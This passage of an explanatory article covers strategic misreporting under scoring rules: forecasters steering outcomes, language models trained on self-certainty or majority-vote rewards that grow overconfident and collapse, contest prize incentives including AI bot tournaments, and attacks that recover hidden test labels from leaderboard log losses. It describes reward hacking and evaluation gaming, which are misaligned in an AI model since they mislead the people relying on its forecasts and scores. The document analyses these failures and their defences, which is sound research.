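Hudson's solution is to make at least two forecasters compete. Each forecaster's final score is her own score minus the average of the others', so the final scores sum to zero. An event that is easier to predict improves everyone's own score by the same amount, so nobody gains from steering towards it. The decision maker also judges each option by the most favourable forecast for it. If one forecaster says 20% for the first option and her rival honestly says 50%, the decision maker still takes it. Her expected loss is 0.916 and her rival's is 0.693, so lying lowers her expected final score by 0.223.

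Hudson proves that under these two rules, in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the option she would prefer if she knew the truth, and all forecasters report its chances honestly. Any scoring system that treats actions, outcomes and forecasters symmetrically must be zero-sum to achieve this.

The same subtraction helps in the running example, where there is no choice between options. Suppose an editor publishes the average of two forecasters' reports, and both report 0.96. If one forecaster moves to 0.87, the true chance becomes 0.832, and she wins with an expected loss of 0.459 against the other's 0.575. The forecasters keep undercutting each other until both report 0.5.

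Hudson also tested the idea on a simulated decision with eight actions and eight outcomes. The models trained on cross-entropy, with a gradient that included their effect on the decision. Without competition, their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, while the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum competition, both kept improving. In a second experiment, competition between two differing predictions from one model removed manipulation that the model had already learned, and did so faster than removing the model's effect on the decision from the gradient. The main theorems assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities, which real ones don't, and the simulation is small.

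### Labels that come from the model itself

In the running example, the true chance moves 0.8 times as far as the report. If it moves exactly as far, f(p) = p and every report is a fixed point. This happens when a model's labels are sampled from its own predictions. The divergence is then always zero, and expected log loss equals the entropy of the report, which is 0.693 at 0.5, 0.325 at 0.9, 0.056 at 0.99, and zero at 0 or 1. The model can therefore eliminate its loss by becoming certain of any answer, even a wrong one.

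If the model samples labels from its own predictions and then treats them as fixed data, both terms of the gradient vanish on average, leaving only random drift. A direct reward for certainty restores the influence term. Using the model's most common answer as the label has a similar effect, because an answer with a probability of 60% will almost always be the most common one in a large sample.

In 2025 several research groups began training language models this way on purpose, because it needs no correct answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, a method whose only reward is "self-certainty", the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary to the model's distribution for the next token. The motivation was that language models are often less confident on unfamiliar tasks, so rewarding confidence might strengthen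 good reasoning. The reward grows without limit as the probabilities of unlikely tokens approach zero.

In *Confidence Is All You Need*, Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for assigning high probability to its own responses. After 10 or 20 training steps, its accuracy had risen by 21.2 percentage points on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and by 13.4 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

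Part of such a gain can come from confidence alone. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 60% and is right on 60% of questions. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if it samples its answers, it is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it becomes certain of the same preferred answers, its accuracy rises to 60%. But its confidence rises to 100%, so it is no longer calibrated, and its log loss against the correct answers goes from 0.673 to infinity.

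In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that training on majority votes pushes the probability of the majority answer toward 1, as long as that answer stays the same and each update raises its probability. An update run to completion would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With β = 1, three such updates would raise a probability of 0.60 to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. Real updates are smaller, but the result still holds for them. The researchers also trained a small model on 25 single problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy. On 22 of them, training only raised the probability of the model's initial answer.

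### Early gains and later collapse

The improvement doesn't last. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several base models on three kinds of certainty reward. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little.

Their breakdown of one model's answers to MATH500 shows where the early gain came from.

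| Training step | Right answers in the required format | All right answers | Answers in the wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 | 67 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 | 3 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 | 2 |

By step 20 the model had learned to put its answer in the required box, so it would be marked correct on 28 more answers in a standard test. But it was not solving more problems, and by step 40 it was solving fewer. (The totals are sums of the paper's detailed counts. The paper's printed total for step 40 is 235, which appears to swap right and wrong answers.)

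Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. During training, words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in an argument, became rarer. In one model their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. This evidence is indirect, since a model can use fewer such words and remain calibrated, but it fits the theory.

He and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, comparing rewards based on majority votes with rewards based on correct answers. The two did about equally well at first, but later the majority-vote reward kept rising while the votes became less accurate and test scores fell. They also tuned four settings for each of five certainty rewards, and nearly every combination eventually deteriorated. Even the most stable setup collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

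How the models collapsed depended on the reward formula. A reward that multiplied token probabilities produced very short answers, because each extra token lowers the product. Rewards based on average entropy produced repetitive text, in which each token is easy to predict from the last. Self-certainty led to a slower decline in these tests, but *Two is better than one* (2026) found that it could reduce a model's responses to templates of about 100 tokens with almost no entropy. Its proposed fix combines self-certainty with voting and an extra constraint on training.

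A response can also have high average self-certainty even if the model is unsure of some tokens, as *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) observes. In one example, mean self-certainty rose from 93.74 at the best checkpoint to 101.60 at the last, where the model checked its work repeatedly and still got the answer wrong.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse in accuracy to changes that many problems share. Sharpening each problem separately would leave the model with its original majority answers, so it can't explain why accuracy falls so far. Each problem sharpens more slowly when there are more problems in training, but a tendency shared by all of them grows at the same rate however many there are, so with enough problems it dominates. Removing this shared tendency prevented collapse in a simplified setting, but in a full network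 another one took its place.

This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that small training sets avoid collapse. They also trained a model on six problems, one at a time, where its most rewarded samples were mostly wrong, but it went on to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. Certainty rewards can therefore be useful for brief training on a few problems, as long as nobody assumes the resulting confidence is accurate.

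For longer training, He and colleagues favour rewards from outside the model, such as running a program against tests or checking a formal proof. The model can't make a wrong answer pass these checks by being sure of it. But an outside check alone doesn't protect calibration, since *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse.

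## Forecasting contests: prizes for rank, leaked scores and calibration tests

Most forecasting contests use proper scores, and the forecasts rarely change the outcomes. Contestants can still gain by misreporting, because contests usually award prizes for high rank instead of paying contestants according to their scores. The report most likely to win a prize may not be the one with the best expected score.

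### A prize for first place

Suppose two forecasters compete on a single event that both believe has a 60% chance, and the better score wins. If both report 0.60, they tie and a coin toss decides the winner. If one of them reports 0.61 instead, she scores better whenever the event occurs, which raises her chance of winning from 50% to 60% and worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0001. She would win just as often by reporting 0.99, so the prize doesn't limit how far she exaggerates.

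Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analysed forecasters who care both about their score and about beating a rival. Such a forecaster should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than those she believes, so well-calibrated forecasters can look overconfident. Someone using the forecasts can correct for this only after working out how much each forecaster wanted to win.

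If forecasters care only about winning the prize, their reports can lose nearly all their information. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) works out a case with one event and two forecasters, one who knows the true chance and one who knows nothing. If the true chance is 0.3, the informed forecaster reports 0 and the uninformed one picks 0 or 1 at random, so a reader can't tell from the reports that the chance was 0.3. The informed forecaster wins 60% of the time, and neither forecaster could do better by changing strategy while the other kept theirs.

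*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition to predict American college basketball games on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and what his competitors were likely to submit. He then searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing in the top five, the places that carried prizes.

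Monroe and colleagues show that even over many events, where luck tends to average out, the best forecaster can have a reason to be too cautious. Suppose there are 20 events, each with a 70% chance of going the way she expects, and her only rival reports 0.5 for all of them. If she reports 0.7, she gets the better Brier score as long as fewer than eight events go against her. If she reports 0.6, she still wins when eight do. Her expected score is worse, but her chance of winning rises from 83% to 92%, with ties broken at random.

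They prove that in a contest like this, with one informed forecaster and enough events, the informed forecaster always does better by hedging than by staying close to her beliefs. But the gain can be tiny, since in the example with 200 events she already wins more than 99% of the time by reporting honestly. Their result for two contestants is more encouraging. Both will report roughly what they believe if each thinks she could win and is unsure enough about the other's reports. These conditions are more likely to hold in shorter contests, because the gap between a strong and a weak forecaster's scores grows over many events.

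### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. The prize can depend on the outcomes in only finitely many ways, but there are infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must give the same chance of winning, as 0.61 and 0.99 did in the first example.

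Their solution is to hold a lottery, which they call ELF. For a single event with n contestants,

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is a reward between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score. These chances always add up to 1. A contestant's report affects only her own score, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her expected score, which means being honest. (Hudson's competing forecasters, in the previous section, had the same subtraction in their scores.) In the first example, reporting 0.60 gives her a 50% chance of the prize, 0.61 gives 49.995%, and claiming certainty gives 42%.

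The most accurate contestant always has the best chance in ELF's lottery. "Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions" proves that, with two contestants and one event, no contest that rewards honest reporting can give the better forecaster a higher chance, under mild conditions. But the lottery is very random, because scores lie between 0 and 1 and so nobody's chance among n contestants can exceed 2/n. With 100 contestants, a perfect forecaster would win at most 2% of the time, even if the other 99 were certain of the wrong answer. Adding events doesn't raise this limit, because ELF averages the chances over them.

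A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Reporting honestly is still the best strategy if what a contestant knows about one event is irrelevant to the others. With independent events, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 1 as the number of events grows, though sometimes slowly. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always reports 0.7 while the other always reports 0.8. The better forecaster wins the prize 54% of the time after 100 events and 84% of the time after 10,000. Awarding the prize for the better total score would pick her 86% of the time after 100 events, if neither forecaster changed their reports.

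Neither lottery can use the log score, because a log loss has no upper limit and a chance of winning can't fall below zero. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, again under mild conditions, no strictly honest contest can always favour the forecaster with the better expected log score.

A contest can pick out the better forecaster more reliably if its organisers accept reports that are only approximately honest. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) borrows methods from online learning that do this. In a common version, the organisers hold one lottery at the end, and each contestant's chance of winning is proportional to e^(ηS), where S is her total score and η is a small constant. If η is 0.1 and there are many contestants, one who believes an event has probability 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.71. In the example with reports of 0.7 and 0.8, the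 better forecaster would win about 95% of the time after 3,000 events, compared with 71% under a separate lottery for each event.

For a given accuracy, the number of events needed grows only logarithmically with the number of contestants. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) extends the approach to related events, such as the games of a playoff, where an early upset changes who is likely to win the title. It shows that reports stay close to beliefs when the related events come in separate blocks.

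### Prizes in contests for AI forecasters

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, criticised the forecasting site Metaculus for giving tournament prizes to the top few finishers, which encouraged people to distort their probabilities for a better chance of placing. Metaculus has since changed its prize rules. Until March 2024, according to its *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster's share of the prize pool depended on the exponential of her total score, which was built from logarithms.

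That exponential undid the logarithm. Suppose each question multiplied a forecaster's share by the ratio of her probability for the actual outcome to the other forecasters' median probability. If she believes an event has a 30% chance and the median is 20%, then on average an honest report multiplies her share by 1.06 and a report near 1 multiplies it by 1.5. This is essentially the linear score again. A forecaster with a small share who wanted the highest expected winnings would have reported a probability near 1 for whichever outcome she thought the others underrated. Sylvain reports in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* that a single user sometimes won over 90% of the prize pool.

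Metaculus's current prize rule uses peer scores. On each question, a forecaster's peer score is 100 times the difference between her log score and the average log score of the others. Her prize is proportional to the square of her total, or zero if the total is negative. Metaculus calls this rule "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions.

The qualification matters because the expected square of a total is the square of its expected value plus its variance, so a forecaster can gain a little by taking risks. Suppose she believes 0.8 and everyone else reports 0.6. Her best report is about 0.89 if she expects a total of 300 from the other questions, and about 0.81 if she expects 1,200. (These figures ignore her effect on the rivals' totals.) Forecasters therefore have an incentive to exaggerate their disagreement with the others, and it is strongest for those with low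 totals. Someone who expects a total near zero has even more reason to gamble, because a negative total earns the same prize as a total of zero.

AI systems now compete under scores of this kind. From January to April 2026, Metaculus ran a contest in which 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, with $50,000 in prizes for outside developers. It ranked the bots by the sum of their peer scores, each taken at a single moment while the question was open. GreeneiBot2 won with a total of 5,442. With a total that high, the squared rule would give a bot almost no reason to exaggerate, since the best report in the example would be 0.803.

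The runner-up scored 5,293, and chance could easily explain the gap between the top two. A single prize for first place would therefore have depended largely on luck, and taking extra risks could have helped a bot win it. Under the squared rule, the winner's prize would be only about 6% larger than the runner-up's. Metaculus' *FutureEval* programme runs shorter contests every two weeks, where the incentive to exaggerate could be stronger if bots' totals are smaller.

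The rules of Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* close another loophole by allowing each user only one prize-eligible bot. With two, a developer could have one report probabilities near 0 and the other near 1 on the same uncertain questions, and one of them would be bound to do well. The 2017 basketball contest allowed two entries per person.

Metaculus' analysis of the contest compares the bots' accuracy but doesn't test whether any bot exaggerated its probabilities to win. Metaculus prompts its own bots for a probability without mentioning a prize or rivals. A developer could still adjust the model's answers before submitting them, as Landgraf did with his basketball forecasts, but there is no direct evidence that anyone has.

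### Reading hidden labels off a leaderboard

Many machine-learning contests show contestants their log loss on the test data while the contest is still running. Usually only a contestant's best or final submission counts, so a bad earlier one doesn't hurt her final rank. She can therefore submit probabilities she doesn't believe to see what loss they get.

Suppose a test set has two labels, each 0 or 1, and a contestant reports a 2/3 chance that the first is 1 and a 3/4 chance that the second is 1.

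| True labels | Probability given to both labels | Log loss shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 6/12 | 0.347 |
| 0 and 1 | 3/12 | 0.693 |
| 1 and 0 | 2/12 | 0.896 |
| 0 and 0 | 1/12 | 1.242 |

The four losses are all different, so she can work out both labels from her leaderboard score. She can then give each correct label probability 1 and get a loss of zero. Her final submission is honest, given what she now knows, and the log loss is still proper, but the assumption that the reporter doesn't know the outcomes no longer holds.

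Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used the log loss reported by a real contest to work out test labels. Entrants had to sort 512 medical images for cervical cancer screening into three categories, and they could check their log loss on the whole test set up to five times a day. Whitehill investigated a few images at a time. He gave them carefully chosen probabilities, gave the images he hadn't reached 1/3 for each category, and entered the labels he had already worked out as near certainties. The other images contributed known amounts to the loss, so he subtracted these and compared the remainder with the loss that each possible labelling of the images under investigation would produce.

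The number of images Whitehill could test at once depended on how precisely the loss was reported. Six images have 729 possible labellings, and each needs a distinguishable loss. Kaggle and similar platforms also stop entrants from reporting probabilities too close to zero, which limits how far apart the losses can be. Whitehill found suitable probabilities for six images but not for seven. After 98 submissions he had recovered all 512 labels, which gave him a loss of 0.00000 and fourth place out of 848 without training a classifier.

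After this first stage, the organisers enlarged the test set and decided the $100,000 prize on all of it. Whitehill had no information about the new images, so he assigned each category a probability of 1/3 and fell to 225th. He still beat 623 entrants because the labels he had recovered made up a quarter of the final test set. His main recommendation is to judge contestants only on data that the leaderboard has never scored.

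Later work made the method faster, and *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (2020) shows how to recover all the labels from one submission. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple way to do this with prime numbers. The attacker assigns a different prime v to each case and reports v/(1 + v) as the chance that its label is 1. The table above used the primes 2 and 3, so the product of the denominators is 12. Multiplying the probability of the true labels by 12 gives 6, 3, 2 or 1, and the prime factors of this number show which labels are 1. Every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so in principle the method works for any number of labels.

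In practice, ordinary computer arithmetic can't hold such large products. Aggarwal and colleagues recovered every label from a single score for up to 10 cases, but never recovered all the labels for more than 47. They avoided the problem by using one submission for every five labels. On a set of 25,000 film reviews, this recovered every label with about 50 milliseconds of computation, but it would take 5,000 submissions, so a daily limit on submissions would offer some protection.

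Adding noise to the displayed loss gives limited protection, because a contestant can make her reports extreme enough for the effect of a label to exceed any fixed amount of noise. If the organisers reject probabilities below 10⁻¹⁵, one label can change the average loss over 1,000 cases by at most 0.035 nats. Noise of up to 0.02 nats either way could then hide a single label from a contestant who makes only one submission, but it would also hide small differences between honest contestants.

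Aggarwal and colleagues suggest randomly changing some of the test labels before computing scores. If the organisers flipped each label with 10% probability, a contestant who recovered the altered labels would still get about 10% of the true labels wrong. Blum and Hardt proposed another defence in 2015, the Ladder, which updates a contestant's displayed score only when a new submission clearly beats her previous best. Submissions designed to extract labels usually score badly, so she would learn little from them.

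A contestant can also learn about the labels unintentionally, by trying many versions of a model and keeping the one with the best leaderboard score. Blum and Hardt showed that a similar method works with random guesses. Someone can submit many of them, keep those that score well and combine them into a better-than-chance answer.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

Organisers could test each forecaster only for calibration instead of ranking them, but such a test is much easier to game than a proper score. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

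She has to randomize because the outcomes might depend on her method. Suppose it rains whenever she reports less than 50% and stays dry otherwise. If she chooses her forecasts by a fixed rule, she will be badly miscalibrated. If she draws them at random, the weather can depend on her method but not on the result of each draw.

In one simple method, the forecaster keeps a running balance for each probability she reports, equal to the number of rainy days when she reported it minus the number those reports implied. Suppose the balance is +2 for reports of 0.5, which were too low, and −3 for reports of 0.6, which were too high. She now reports 0.5 with probability 3/5 and 0.6 with probability 2/5. Rain would push the balance for 0.5 further from zero and the balance for 0.6 closer to it, and a dry day would do the opposite. With these odds, the two effects almost cancel on average, whether it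 rains or not. The remainder depends on the gap between 0.5 and 0.6, which she can shrink by using a finer scale.

She can always find a suitable pair of neighbouring numbers, or else a number with a balance of zero that she can report by itself. The balance for 0 is never negative and the balance for 1 is never positive, so the sign must change somewhere between them.

A proper score would expose a forecaster who passes a calibration test without predicting well. Foster and Hart (2023) give an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, where lower is better. The calibration test gives the first forecaster no credit for distinguishing rainy days from dry ones.

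In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni showed that the problem extends beyond calibration to any test that uses a finite number of forecasts and outcomes. If someone who reports the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever process generates the data, then someone who knows nothing about that process can randomise their forecasts so that they also have at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the data turn out to be.

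The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature picks the data at random from a distribution that the forecaster knows, she can report the true probabilities and pass 95% of the time. The minimax theorem then implies that she has a single randomized strategy that does at least as well against every sequence, even if she doesn't know nature's distribution. The proof shows that this strategy exists, but computing it may be impractical for a complicated test.

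A test that allows a maximum log loss of 0.3 would fail someone who knows nothing about a fair coin, but it would also fail a forecaster who correctly gives each toss a 50% chance, for a loss of 0.693. Sandroni's result doesn't cover such a test, because the test fails some people who know the true probabilities. No fixed threshold can show whether a high loss comes from the forecaster's ignorance or from unpredictable events unless the organisers already know how predictable the events are.

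### Comparing two forecasters by likelihood

The organisers don't need to know how predictable the events are if they have a second forecaster for comparison. In 2008 Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein studied a test that picks whichever of two forecasters assigned the higher likelihood to the data. If one forecaster knows the true probabilities and reports them, either the test identifies her with high probability or the other forecaster's predictions are close to hers in most periods. The number of periods required is finite and doesn't depend on the process that generates the data.

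The main reason is short. Let p be the probability that the informed forecaster's reports give to a whole sequence of outcomes, and q the probability from the uninformed forecaster's reports. The average of the likelihood ratio q/p, weighted by how often each sequence really occurs, is at most

Σ p × (q/p) = Σ q = 1

A positive quantity with an average of at most 1 can exceed 20 no more than 5% of the time. So if an uninformed forecaster has to beat an informed forecaster's likelihood by a factor of 20, she has at most a 5% chance, and randomising doesn't raise that chance. The argument requires her reported probabilities to sum to 1, so the limit wouldn't hold for the Parameter Golf caches, whose probabilities summed to far more than 1.

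In the earlier example, half of the events have an 80% chance and the rest a 20% chance. After 30 events, a forecaster who can tell the two kinds apart has about a 97% chance of having a higher likelihood than one who always says 50%.

The assumption that she reports honestly is strong if she gains by winning. In this example she could report 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, and she would win about 99.9% of the time. This is the same incentive to hedge that Monroe and colleagues found under the Brier score. The comparison also can't show that either forecaster is informed, because one of them will usually have the higher likelihood even if both are ignorant.

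In the same year, Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed testing each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts, such as the days when one said 80% and the other 50%. A forecaster who knows the true process passes in the long run, whatever the others do. If such a forecaster takes part, an ignorant one fails for all but a topologically small set of processes. This does not guarantee that the ignorant forecaster will rarely pass, because a topologically small set can still have high probability.

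### Calibration measures that reward honesty

A calibration test can also give an informed forecaster a reason to misreport. Suppose she correctly gives ten events a 50% chance each, and seven of them occur. She then has to forecast four events that she knows won't happen. If she reports 0% for them, seven of the ten events she gave a 50% chance will still have occurred. If she reports 50% for all four, seven of fourteen will have occurred, and her calibration will look perfect. Each false report would add 0.693 nats to her log loss.

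Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, found serious problems of this kind in all the existing measures they examined. For some simple processes, a forecaster could get an almost zero penalty by misreporting, while the penalty for honest reports grew much faster with the number of forecasts. They propose computing calibration on a random subset of the forecasts, using a measure that changes smoothly with the reports. A forecaster then can't be sure that her false reports will be counted with the errors she wants to offset. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's penalty is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

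Random subsets don't remove every incentive to misreport. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) found that U-calibration, which is designed to protect people who base decisions on forecasts, also rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty. The measure can also jump after a tiny change in a report, which creates a separate problem that largely disappears when the event probabilities are slightly noisy.

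The difficulty depends on whether forecasts come one at a time. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) covers forecasts made in a batch, where the forecaster makes all her reports before seeing any outcomes. It constructs measures that are truthful, meaning that honest reports always minimise them on average. They are also complete and sound, which roughly means they approach zero for calibrated forecasts and stay well above zero for miscalibrated ones. Squared error is truthful too, but it isn't complete, because an honest forecaster of fair coin tosses scores 0.25 however many tosses there are.

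We can see why a batch is easier by sorting independent events into a few large groups according to their reports. In each group, add up the differences between report r and outcome y, then square the total. If p is the true chance of each event, the expected sum of these squares is

Σ over groups of (Σ (r − p))² + Σ p(1 − p)

where the last sum covers all events. It is the same however the forecaster groups them, and the first part is zero if every report is true. So no other reports can do better on average.

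When outcomes arrive between reports, the forecaster knows part of each group's total before she makes the next report. In the example with seven events out of ten, she could use her next four reports to bring the total back to zero. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) improves on the approximation of Haghtalab and colleagues, but it also shows that when forecasts are made one at a time, no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful, so some incentive to misreport must remain.
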